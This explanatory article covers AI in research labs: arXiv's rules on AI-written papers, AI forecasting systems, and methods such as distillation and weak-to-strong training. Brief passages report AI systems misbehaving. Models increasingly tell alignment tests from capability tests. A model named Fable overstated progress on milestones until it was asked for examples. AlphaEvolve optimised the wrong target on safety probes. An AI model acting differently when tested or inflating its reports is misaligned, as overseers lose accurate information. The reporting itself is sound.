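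A paper with an invented reference may still contain good results, but no author opened that reference, so readers deciding whether to build on the paper may wonder what else went unchecked. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv, the website where AI researchers usually post papers before peer review, wrote in May 2026 that if a submission contains proof that its authors didn't check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in" it, 404 Media reported.

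arXiv therefore suspends such authors for a year. Besides invented references, it counts comments the model left behind, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. An algorithm picks out suspect papers and readers can report others, according to CERN Courier (2026). After the year is over, arXiv may require some authors to submit only work that has already passed peer review, typically for their next three papers.

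The rule catches careless authors more easily than dishonest ones, because a quick search is enough to find and remove a fake reference. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that the main difficulty is testing and deploying detection tools, because they are soon out of date.

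### Twice as many papers in two years

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes on arXiv's behalf that AI tools are helping to drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. Submissions per author are rising sharply too, which growth in the number of researchers wouldn't explain.

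Authors who publish more papers do not necessarily produce more knowledge. According to Gault (2026), arXiv complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of researchers who split one study into several articles. Emi found that ICLR papers with more AI text received worse scores, and *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* had already found more AI-modified text in rejected ICLR papers than in accepted ones. Neither result proves that using a model makes a paper worse, since an author in a hurry will probably both rely more on the model and run fewer experiments.

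arXiv has tried several ways to reduce the load on its volunteer moderators. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that hadn't passed peer review, on the grounds that models had written too many of them. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested this reasoning with two detection methods. AI-written text was indeed more common in review articles. But ordinary research papers are so much more numerous that they included almost six times as many AI-written ones, so the ban left most of the problem alone.

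In October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. September's submissions had produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers, and Dietterich said that a relatively small proportion of authors took up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If the limit held, at least 21,000 people submitted papers that month. Stopping the most prolific authors may therefore spare moderators the worst papers without reducing the total much.

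Avasthi (2026), in a blog post drafted with Claude's help, objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the hours its moderators can spare. A person whose agents run analyses overnight can legitimately get from a question to a result in days, and the limit holds that person back as much as it does a spammer. This problem will grow as agents improve. Still, moderators can't tell a good fast paper from a bad fast one without reading it, and their reading hasn't sped up to match. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its tools. An AI lab looking for ideas to try in its next model faces a similar difficulty, since more papers help only if its staff can find the good ones.

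### Asking Claude before a colleague

The clearest change in everyday correspondence inside the labs is in who answers technical questions. At OpenAI, new posts have fallen in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as the company knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026. One team stopped holding them and spends the time improving its systems instead.

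That team is a small example of bootstrapping, because current models answer routine questions while the people who used to answer them improve the infrastructure for the next model. The fall in posts is weaker evidence, because more reliable infrastructure would also reduce the number of questions, and the count excludes private messages between colleagues.

In the 53 interviews for Anthropic's December 2025 study, employees said they now took questions to Claude first that they once took to colleagues. One said that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude, but also that they asked "way more questions" than before. The increase in questions partly offsets the smaller share that goes to colleagues. For example, a person who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks thirty, 85% of them to Claude, would still take four or five to colleagues, and those are likely to be the hard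 ones. Another employee said they depended on their team 80% less but called the remaining 20% "crucial".

About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together. Others missed having colleagues come to them with questions. A senior engineer found it sad that junior staff came by less often, but admitted that they got better answers and learned faster. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so employees with strong feelings about Claude may be overrepresented. The study also predates the models that Anthropic's staff use now, and asking Claude instead of colleagues has probably become more common since.

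The Anthropic employee who missed colleagues' requests for help called the old way of working a "gift economy of small favors", in which each request created a small debt and made two people more aware of each other's work. For example, a senior engineer who helps with a script may learn that another team is about to repeat a failed experiment. When someone asks a question in a shared channel, others can also find the answer later, whereas an answer in a private session with Claude usually helps one person.

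Fung, a member of the team that makes Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that the team worked with its agents so much that it "could start being a lonely experience". Anthropic introduced hackathons and lunches at which employees program in pairs and show each other how they use Claude Code. Fung said she learned something every time she watched someone else work.

The labs' published figures give much less detail about email, meeting notes and status reports. At OpenAI, agents produced more output in the "Communicate" category in August than in January, but the company doesn't say how much of it was status reports or whether people read them. The count covers coding agents, so it could miss emails that researchers drafted in an ordinary chatbot.

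Whether a model-drafted report saves the company time depends on how long colleagues spend reading it and what they learn from it. If the model saves a researcher twenty minutes but makes her weekly report a page longer, and ten colleagues each spend three more minutes reading it, the team loses ten minutes. If the report stays short and one of those colleagues learns from it that someone has already tried his planned experiment and failed, it may save him a week.

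## How are AI systems used in forecasting?

AI researchers who spend a week on an experiment are predicting, usually without saying so, that it has a fair chance of showing something. They also make longer-range forecasts, such as when a rival will release its next model or what next year's systems will be able to do. Language models can now do most of the work of making an explicit forecast. In 2026, the best automated forecasters did about as well as professionals on questions whose answers became known within a few months.

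### From question to probability

Early in 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a stock market listing before March 15. A forecaster first checks what counts as filing, since a confidential draft might not. She then looks for a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. She might find that 5% of comparable companies file within any ten weeks. She then reads the news for reasons to go higher or lower, and might raise her estimate to 10% after seeing a report that OpenAI is talking to banks. If nothing has happened by the end of February, she lowers her estimate because less time remains.

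In Metaculus's bot tournaments, people write the questions and bots do most of the remaining work. *FutureEval Spring Results* includes the prompt for Metaculus's own bots. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to No, and one that leads to Yes. The prompt also includes the statement that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Each bot does this five times and submits a combined answer. The bots don't need to update their forecasts because each question is open to them for only an hour and a half.

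Human forecasters use models mainly for research. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose agent read Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's election board. He estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

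### The Brier score

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over N questions, the score is the average:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events, and eight of them happen. Each of the eight adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to her total and each of the other two adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so her average score is 0.16. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. A colleague who gave all ten events 95% would score 0.18, because his higher confidence would raise his score on the two misses by more than it lowered it on the other eight.

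The score also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p = q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

### How a forecasting system works

The language models of early 2024 were poor forecasters on their own. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, found that the best of them, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208 without access to news (lower is better). They built a system around it that split each question into sub-questions, searched news archives, rated the articles for relevance and summarised the top fifteen. Two versions of GPT-4 then produced three forecasts each, and the system took a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the extremes. On 914 questions from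 after the models' training data ended, the system scored 0.179, while the combined forecasts of people on the sites that posed the questions scored 0.149. An average of the two that gave the human forecasts four times as much weight did slightly better than either, at 0.146.

To make one of the two versions, Halawi and colleagues had models write 73,632 forecasts with reasoning for old questions, selected about 13,000 that were more accurate than the crowd's, and trained GPT-4 on the most recent 6,000.

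*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents research a question independently, each choosing its next search based on what it has just read. At first the team had another model combine the agents' answers into a final number, but this did worse than a plain average because the model gave outliers too much weight. A supervisor agent now looks for points where the others disagree and runs more searches to settle them.

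The last step is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, perhaps 60% where 85% would be right. Bridgewater's system corrects this with Platt scaling, which in its simplest form converts the probability into odds, raises the odds to a power fitted on past questions, and converts the result back into a probability. With a power of 1.5, for example, 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1), and 20% becomes 11%.

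*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that the fifteen best bots in a survey of the autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question. The software around the model improved the top five bots roughly as much as nine months of progress in the models would have.

### People who forecast with an assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether consulting a model improves people's own forecasts. In November 2023 they gave 991 online participants six questions with numerical answers, including how many AI papers would appear on arXiv that December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control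 group had an older, weaker model that was instructed not to forecast.

Errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% smaller with the deliberately poor one. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance. The poor assistant's own answers were very inaccurate. When the team asked it directly how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean, its figure was almost six times too high. A question about Bitcoin's computing power had a large effect on the averages. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. This result is closer to what one would expect, but the team only ran this analysis after seeing the data.

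The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't isolate why the assistants helped. Participants could enter any number, and many probably had no idea how many commercial flights operate on a given day. Even a bad estimate from an assistant may have kept them from being wrong by a factor of a hundred. If so, a researcher who already knows the right order of magnitude would gain much less. The control group also had an AI assistant, so the gain wasn't measured against unaided people.

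A newer trial, reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), did include people without AI. In it, 78 people in Berkeley forecast live questions from Polymarket, a site where traders bet on events. Those without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, while the four AI models scored 0.055 by themselves. Most of the people who had a model largely accepted its answers, but still scored 0.104, worse than the models alone. Nine people used the model to confirm what they already thought and scored 0.317, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Another nine questioned the model's reasoning and added their own, and scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035.

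Most participants would have done better to submit the model's number unchanged, which suggests that human review can make a forecast worse. The trial can't show that arguing with a model makes anyone a better forecaster, because the last two groups are very small and Ming sorted participants by how they had chosen to work.

### Bots against professionals in 2026

People and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's system came third. In September AI systems took the top two places, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that no AI had won before. Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions, and de Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

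Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past record, and the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions. It combines each team's forecasts and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so bots that gave it a 65% chance when the professionals gave it 80% lose about 21 points. The bots trailed by an average of 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

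In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points over the summer. This is a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time by chance. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The two sides also work under different conditions. In the spring, the professionals had three days per question and could discuss it, while the bots had ninety minutes.

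The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion in July from the institute's own benchmark. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that these superforecasters had worked largely alone, though they normally do better in teams, and had barely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

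Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and most forecasters see the current market price or crowd estimate before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 sets of forecasts with those prices. It found that 442 were less accurate than the price and none was demonstrably better, including the superforecasters'. Without the price, the benchmark's simplest bots, which also lack news search, did hardly better than answering 50% to every question. Good results on market questions may therefore be weak evidence of how well a system would answer a lab's questions about its own research, which usually have no price to start from.

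### Assistants in studies of AI progress

Organisations that study AI progress also use AI systems for tasks that support forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a language model to filter out poor questions for ForecastBench, according to Alur and colleagues. Good Judgment uses AI for tasks ranging from writing questions to drafting reports, but always keeps people involved in client work.

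According to METR's *Notes* (2026), Amy Deng studied 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by the organisation's technical staff for signs of how much time the tool saved. In November, Uzay Girit and two colleagues had AI agents explore 55 tests of AI models, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability. METR's researchers also looked ahead without a model's help in March, when they held a tabletop exercise in which they worked as if they had AI systems that could handle 200-hour tasks.

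*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews ten predictions its author made in January about what AI systems would be able to do by the end of the year. The author checked them in August with a lot of help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable judged that an AI had probably organised a child's birthday party by itself somewhere without anyone documenting it. Sol was doubtful, and the author leaned towards Sol. Fable also judged at first that AI could already make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph of instructions, but when the author asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

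The author concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. The models saved a lot of searching, but without the request for examples, the score would have included a film that nobody could find.

### Leaked answers and shared errors

The quickest way to test a forecasting system is a backtest, in which it forecasts events that have already happened, but it is difficult to keep the answers from the system. Alur and colleagues give the example of a system that must predict, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. It searches for "Google stock price analysis" and finds an article that has since been updated to report that the price did reach $190. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked such information. The answer can also be in the model's training data, and instructing the model to ignore it doesn't work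 well.

Bridgewater's system scored 0.108 in a backtest on ForecastBench, against 0.111 for superforecasters. The difference is small enough that even a few leaks of later information could affect the comparison. The team's checks suggest that leaks don't explain the result, but its live test covered only 64 markets, too few to confirm this. Live tournaments such as Metaculus's avoid leaks, but they take months, and newer models may be out by the time they end.

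Averaging several forecasts has a different weakness. It works because errors partly cancel, which they can't do if every forecaster makes the same ones. For *n* unbiased forecasts with equally large errors and a correlation of *r* between them, averaging multiplies the expected Brier score by

r + (1 − r)/n

Combining three forecasts lowers the score by more than half when their correlation is 0.2, but by only 15% when it is 0.77.

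*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The difference is probably exaggerated. Spiro measured each error as the probability minus the outcome, so two forecasters who independently say 70% both have an error of 0.7 if the event doesn't happen. The human figures come from other research, which may have measured something different. The models were also older and had no access to news.

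Some bot makers add a model from another company to their mix because its errors differ from those of the other models. Simply adding more bots doesn't help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the best ten did.

If a lab's researchers all ask the same model which ideas are worth trying, shared errors could also lead them all to drop the same good idea. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites work by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the group's combined judgement worse. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent sign of it, though their participants were members of the public rather than colleagues who work together every day.

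### Questions nobody can score yet

Calibration depends on feedback, and a forecast about 2035 can't be checked until then. A correction fitted to questions that resolve within three months may be wrong for questions that take ten years. Some long-range questions also have no base rate. There are no past cases of AI systems taking over AI research to count, so forecasters model the process instead. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios, built one such model, which Thomas Kwa of METR simplified to eight parameters. An AI assistant could quickly run such a model a thousand times, but the results would still depend on which parameter values people considered plausible.

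Forecasts about AI pose other problems for a language model. Its training data ends before its release and mostly describes weaker systems, so without a search it may not know what current models can do. It may also have to judge itself. For example, one milestone Fable helped to check was playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old, and part of the evidence was that Fable had finished one in June. Fable's generous verdicts on the party and the film are a good reason to ask for examples, although they came from a single forecaster's exercise and don't establish a general bias.

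A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts. If a lab's model predicts automated research within two years, and the lab responds by moving computing power into automating research, that outcome becomes more likely.

Labs could learn much faster from forecasts about their own experiments. The researcher who compared early and late maths training could have asked a model beforehand for the probability of a gap of more than two points, then scored its answer once both runs had finished. After a few hundred such forecasts, her team would know whether the model's advice about experiments was better than the team's own.

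## How can a less capable model help to make a more capable one?

A model can fix a training script without being as good as the model the script will produce. It is harder to see how a weaker model could teach a stronger one anything. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of maths problems, and its developers train a new model to copy its answers. A perfect copy would also solve 30% and make the same mistakes on the rest. To do better, the new model has to learn from information that isn't in the old model's first answers.

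### Sixteen attempts and a checker

Many answers are easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm them is quick. Similarly, developers can check a program by running its tests, or a maths answer by comparing it with a known solution.

They can therefore have the old model attempt each problem sixteen times, keep the answers that pass, and train the new model on those. If the model has a chance *p* of being right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts is

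1 − (1 − p)^k

If an older model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts will be correct. The new model then trains on the correct answers, so it practises giving on its first attempt the kind of answer that the old model gave about one time in three. Reinforcement learning also relies on answers being easier to check than to produce.

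When *p* is an average, the formula overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed, because real problems vary in difficulty. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a small open model solved 51.8% of the easier problems with a single answer and 89.9% with at least one of sixteen. If every problem had been equally hard, the second figure would have been practically 100%. Extra attempts help much less on problems the model rarely solves. If it has a 1% chance on each attempt, sixteen attempts produce a correct answer only 15% of the time.

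Checkers make mistakes too. Suppose one accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers from the model that is right 30% of the time, it keeps all 300 correct ones and 35 wrong ones, so about 10% of the new training data is wrong, compared with 70% without the checker. But on problems the model solves 1% of the time, the same checker would keep 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones. Most of the training data would then be wrong on the problems from which the new model has the most to learn.

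Without a reliable test, developers have to pick the best answer some other way, such as by a majority vote or a score from another model. Extra samples make a good answer more likely to appear but don't make it easier to recognise, as *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) explains. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that these selection methods stopped improving at around 100 samples per problem, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising and eventually passed 95%. On a harder set in the geometry study, going from eight samples to sixteen raised that share from 60% to 69%, but a model trained to pick the answer was right 38% of the time in both cases.

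Researchers also disagree about how much new ability a model gains from training on its own successes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker grades the model's answers. It compares how many problems a model solves in one attempt with how many it solves in 256 attempts. Training can raise the first number and lower the second. The model then becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve but loses some that it used to solve occasionally, so the next round of sampling yields correct answers to fewer problems. If both numbers rise, the next round can collect correct answers to problems that were previously out of reach.

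### Longer thinking and distillation

A model can also give better answers if it computes for longer, either by writing out its reasoning or by answering many times and taking the most common answer. If a model is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and its errors are independent, the majority answer from fifteen attempts will be right 79% of the time. If developers train a new model on these majority answers, it can learn to give in one attempt the answers that the old model needed fifteen attempts to produce. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

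Majority voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of fifteen independent attempts is right only 21% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work that found accuracy doesn't always rise with the number of votes, because the effect depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

Distillation can also combine what several models do well. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes how it trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. It then distilled more than ten of them into one model. The student doesn't simply copy the teachers' finished answers. It writes its own, and at each token the training procedure compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the teachers, above all the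 specialist in that kind of task. The procedure adjusts the student to reduce the difference, which it measures as

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where *p* is the student's probability for a token, *q* is the teacher's, and the sum covers every possible token. Say the student has written "7 × 8 =" and gives 56 a 60% chance and 54 a 40% chance, while the maths teacher gives them 99% and 1%. D is then about 1.18. If training moves the student to 95% and 5%, D falls to 0.04. Because the student is working on its own text, the teacher corrects mistakes that the student really makes, which might never come up in the teacher's own answers.

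Several specialist models can be distilled into one student that is better overall, because each specialist is probably worse than the student outside its own field. But the specialists got their skills from earlier rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and distillation mainly combines those skills.

### Grades from a model

Test suites can't detect whether a summary misses the point or a refusal is needlessly rude, so developers traditionally paid people to compare pairs of answers, then trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced the human judgements about harmful answers with a model's. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and asked a model which of two answers fitted a principle better. The model's choices then guided the training. People still rated how helpful the answers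 were.

Anthropic chose this method partly for speed. If the researchers changed their minds about how the model should behave, they could edit the list instead of collecting new labels from people. They also wanted the model to explain why it objected to a harmful request, because earlier training had made models evasive.

A model can be better at criticising answers than at writing them, for the same reason that people find mistakes when they proofread their own letters. The critic has a complete answer and a specific principle to check it against, and doesn't have to come up with the answer at the same time.

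When DeepSeek trained V4 on tasks that are hard to verify, the model graded its own answers against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning improved its grading along with its writing. DeepSeek says this gives "highly robust scoring" and needs only a small set of human annotations. That would save a lot of money, but a model that misses an error while writing may well miss it again while grading. A program's tests are less likely to miss the same error, unless the same model wrote them.

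### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested what happens when the teacher is much less capable than the student. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct labels for a task. They had it label new examples, and trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained the large model on correct labels as well. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

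PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's performance after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student (the large model trained on the teacher's labels) scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between teacher and ceiling, which is a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5. A student that only matched its teacher would have a PGR of zero.

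The students nearly always beat their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. On chess puzzles, the students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10%.

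Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to how much the large model had already learned about language and chess in pretraining, so the labels mostly had to indicate which task to perform. The small model's mistakes also seem to have been hard to copy, since larger students agreed with them less often than smaller students did. With too much training, though, the students began to copy them. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once.

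To discourage such copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confident predictions even where they differed from the labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, they tried bootstrapping, in which the small model taught a somewhat larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. This worked much better than having the small model teach the largest directly. But it helped only a little in preliminary tests on language tasks, and not at all in predicting preferences.

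The weak teacher therefore helped to bring out abilities that the student already had from its larger pretraining. The experiment doesn't show that a weak model can teach a strong one something pretraining left out. Burns and colleagues also warn that the pretraining data contained many examples of people doing such tasks well, so it may be harder to bring out abilities that exceed any person's. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), proved that, under certain assumptions, a student can beat its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. It also found that the teacher's quality remains a main limitation. AI agents have since done research on this problem.

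### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Gemini models, to speed up the training of Gemini models. The agent, introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), improves programs by trial and error. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps. A person supplies instructions, a starting program, and an evaluator that automatically scores programs, for instance by how fast they run. AlphaEvolve prompts the models with earlier programs to generate changes. It then compiles and scores the new versions, adds the best correct ones to its database, and uses them in later prompts. It also keeps some variety in the database so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

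Gemini Flash, which is fast and cheap, provides many suggestions, and the stronger Gemini Pro provides fewer but better ones. Most of the suggestions can be bad, as long as the evaluator can identify the few good ones.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method of multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was Strassen's algorithm from 1969, which needs 49. The models can't have copied the new method from their training data, because nobody had published one that good. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

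AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini into smaller pieces. This made an important kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%, and found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

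A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but it shortens a hundred-day run by only one day. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, since optimising a kernel went from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by the next year the system was a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, and that it had found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that a similar system made production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development from weeks to hours.

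All this depends on a good evaluator. Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, for use as a safety measure on Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible performance. But results on data it hadn't optimised for lagged behind the scores it was optimising. The researchers had to notice that it was searching for slightly the wrong thing. They typically ran a small search, worked out why the two sets of results differed, and only then ran a larger one.

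### Training data written by models

After one model writes training examples, other models help discard many of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual stages. Developers remove near-duplicates, use a reference model to filter out incoherent text, check the format, and have a judge or reward model score what remains. The judge can be quite small. In *FineInstructions* (2026), a model with 3.8 billion parameters (weights) graded pairs of instructions and answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored 4 or 5.

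To help train an agent, the older model also has to attempt the tasks it writes. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote command-line tasks and then attempted them, producing step-by-step records for a new model to learn from. The researchers removed any task description that shared fourteen consecutive tokens or words with the benchmark they planned to use. They also tried keeping only the attempts that passed tests.

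Some filters remove unusual flaws from the teacher models' output, which the new model could otherwise learn along with the skills. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia removed repetitive reasoning. It also removed answers containing phrases such as "our party", because some teacher models occasionally produced nationalistic narratives.

Nvidia measured the benefit of one kind of model-written data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It took questions from the training portions of public datasets, used a model to generate new ones of the same type, and filtered them. It then tested the effect of adding them by continuing a model's pretraining for 100 billion tokens. The score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while the average code score rose from 73.2 to 75.1 and the maths score hardly changed. Nvidia didn't use the test questions, but the new data imitated the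 format of benchmark questions, so part of the gain on GPQA may come from practice with that format.

Whether the model that writes the training examples matters more than the filter that selects them depends on the data. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, found that the size of the writing model had the largest effect on the trained model, followed by filtering, which is a reason to use the strongest model available. Rephrasing existing text is less demanding, because the source supplies the facts and the model only has to restate them well. *It's All Training* (2026) cites a study called BeyondWeb, in which increasing the rephrasing model's size beyond about three billion parameters brought diminishing returns. A model of that size is tiny by current standards, so a much weaker model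 can usefully prepare text for a frontier model.

*It's All Training* describes an experiment in which the French company Pleias and several universities turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. In a fifth of the questions, the right response was to refuse, correct the question or express doubt. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this text scored 16–17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two others of the same size. One of those was trained on the English Wikipedia about seventeen times over, then separately on answering questions. Training on the exercises was evidently more effective than repeated training on the encyclopedia. But the smaller models that wrote the text had been trained on examples from a frontier model, so this was mostly a case of a strong model helping a weak one.

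### Model collapse

The best-known objection to training on model-written text is that errors build up from one generation to the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) calls this model collapse. Rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions an Alpine flower, and a model writes a thousand new documents, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does. If so, a successor that learns only from those documents won't know the flower exists, and neither will any later model in the line. Over many generations the text becomes less varied.

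Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that, and repeated the process. The models got worse at predicting real text and began to produce strange sentences that the original would never have written. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to text about something "translated into more than 100" languages. But when the researchers mixed in 10% of the original data at each generation, the models got only slightly worse.

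Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories in two ways. In one, each generation's stories replaced the previous dataset, and errors grew. In the other, the new stories joined the originals and all earlier generations' stories, and errors stayed level or fell. The second group had more data, so the researchers also tried replacing the originals with an ever larger amount of model-written text. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that the original data made the difference. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those "original" stories, so even here the real data came from a model.)

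They also proved a result for a simple linear model. If new data replaces old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, generation *i* adds at most 1/i² as much:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After ten generations, the total error is at most about 1.55 times the first generation's error, and it never exceeds 1.64 times that error.

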